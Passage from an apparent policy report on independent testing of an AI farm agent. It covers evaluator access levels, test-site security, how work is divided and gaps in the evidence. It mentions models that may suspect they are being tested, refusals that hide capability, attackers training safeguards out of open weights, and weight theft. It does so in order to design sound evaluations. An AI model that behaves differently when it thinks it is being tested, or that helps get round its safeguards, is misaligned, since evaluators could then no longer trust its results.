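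The centre's start coincides with a new state law, the RAISE Act. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The frameworks help evaluators see what a developer has promised, but to check those promises on an unreleased model, evaluators still need access to the model, which computing power alone does not give them.

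In September 2025, the UK government published a roadmap for a market in third-party AI assurance. It considered accrediting assurance companies but chose to start with individual assessors, through a code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. A consortium was to draft both, along with guidance on what information clients should give assessors. The government also planned an £11 million innovation fund, with a first call in spring 2026. These steps may raise the quality of assessors, but they do not give assessors a right to access models. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for frontier testing.

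### What evaluators need to see

Most tests of the farm's agent need no special access. A facility can use the complete agent as the farmer would, as long as the version stays fixed and the provider shares the logs of every tool call. The tests that are most informative about danger need more access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Measure normal behaviour, with all safeguards on |
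| Fixed version and full reasoning | Repeat a test later, and look for signs that the model suspected a test |
| Version without safeguards | Separate what the model refuses from what it cannot do |
| Permission to train the model further | Try strong elicitation and look for hidden ability |
| Weights and internal activity | Examine or change how the model represents a situation, such as a test |

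Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks through the ordinary interface. The model refuses 90, solves six and fails at four, so it solves 6% of all the tasks but 60% of those it attempts. An attacker who gets around the refusals might solve close to 60% of the tasks, or far fewer if the refused tasks were harder. To find out, the evaluator needs access to a version of the model without safeguards.

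Signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree, with some exceptions, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. But the developer decides which evaluators qualify, and a sector facility with no record in frontier testing would probably not qualify.

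If the weights are public, the evaluator can download them without asking for access. Attackers can also download them and train the safeguards away, so the evaluator should assume that they will.

The people who hold different parts of the agent also keep them from one another. The model's developer protects the weights, the agent's provider protects the scaffold, and the farm has to protect its neighbours' personal data. One solution is to run the test where the protected material is kept, which is why the Luxembourg software is meant to run inside a provider's own systems. A hospital, for example, could test an agent on patient records that never leave the building. This method requires a trustworthy record of what the software did there, but the pilot did not test the audit trail.

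### Securing a test site

The security a site needs depends on what it holds. Ordinary office security is enough for 300 invented e-mails to a farm, as long as the site also has a rule against showing them to clients. A site that stores a model without safeguards needs stronger security, because a thief could use the model.

If a model's weights fill one terabyte, someone could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the network's only outbound connection is limited to one megabit per second, the theft takes about three months, and staff have a fair chance of noticing it. A facility with weights on site would also need locked rooms, background checks, separate accounts for each task and a way to prove that it deleted everything afterwards, so a test farm with visiting students and an open workshop is poorly suited to holding weights.

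A testing facility rarely has to hold a model's weights. The developer can keep them and let evaluators work through a protected connection or at the developer's premises, so the facility has to secure only the evaluators' accounts, the test tasks and the results. This costs less than securing weights, but the developer can usually see what the evaluators ask and could prepare the next version for the same questions. The most sensitive tests may therefore have to run on computers that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls alone.

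During a hacking test, an agent tries to break into systems and may reach real targets by mistake, a risk that a stored photograph or a parked robot does not pose. The supplier, mailbox and bank in the test must therefore be copies on a closed network, and the robot's drive and blades must have no power unless the test needs them. For field trials, the facility should use the ordinary version of the agent, which needs a live connection to the robot and perhaps to a weather service.

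### Dividing the work for the farm's agent

A workable division follows from what each tester can see.

| What needs testing | Who tests it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's stopping, speed limits and person detector | The robot's maker and an agrifoodTEF site; a notified body where machinery law requires one | Robot, dummies and a field; no access to the model |
| Spending cap, address list and map limits | The agent's provider, with a security specialist as an outside check | Test accounts and a complete list of connections |
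| Weeding, orders and e-mail | The testing facility, with agronomists and the farm's staff | The complete agent in a fixed version, with its logs |
| The model's dangerous capabilities | The developer and an independent evaluator or institute, with the AI Office supervising | Versions without safeguards, full reasoning and permission to train |

agrifoodTEF could do the first and third jobs with equipment and people much like those it has, although it would need simulated suppliers and correspondents for the office work. It could host the second. For the fourth it should rely on others.

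Neither the facility nor the model's evaluators have everything they need to test the attack on the payment program. The facility has the program but only the ordinary model, which may refuse to help with the attack. The model's evaluators have a version that does not refuse, but they have never seen the program. The easiest remedy is to send the evaluators a copy of the program with invented account data and have them report any fault to the agent's provider. A small provider may find it hard to get the evaluators to do this, because thousands of companies build agents on the same model.

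### Where the evidence does not join up

Results from separate testers cannot always be combined, even when each result is correct. Suppose the facility finds that the robot's detector misses one person in 1,000 in daylight, and separate tests of the agent show that it starts the robot outside the permitted hours on one day in 100. Multiplying the two gives a one in 100,000 chance that the agent picks the wrong hour and the detector misses the person on a day when somebody is near the robot. But if the wrong hour is dusk, when the detector misses one person in 20, the chance is one in 2,000, or 50 times as high. Nobody had tested the detector at dusk because the operating envelope excluded it.

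A software rule that blocks the robot after sunset would solve this problem. To find others like it, someone has to run the complete agent with the real robot on a staged working day and introduce mistakes where one tester's work ends and another's begins.

Information also gets lost before it reaches the facility and the farmer. The model's evaluator reports to the developer, the developer publishes a summary, and the agent's provider decides what to pass on. Each has confidential information to protect. The developer may report that the model stayed below a danger threshold without naming the scaffold, effort or exact model version used in the test. The facility then cannot tell whether the result applies to the agent it is testing. The duty to settle such matters in a written agreement covers only high-risk systems, so it often will not cover the farm's agent.

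The agent's provider is the natural choice to put the evidence together because it deals with the developer, the robot's maker and the customer. It could keep one file that lists every test with its date, version, tester and conditions, along with the combinations that nobody has tested. If the agent is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require such a file, so the farmer should ask for it in the purchase contract.
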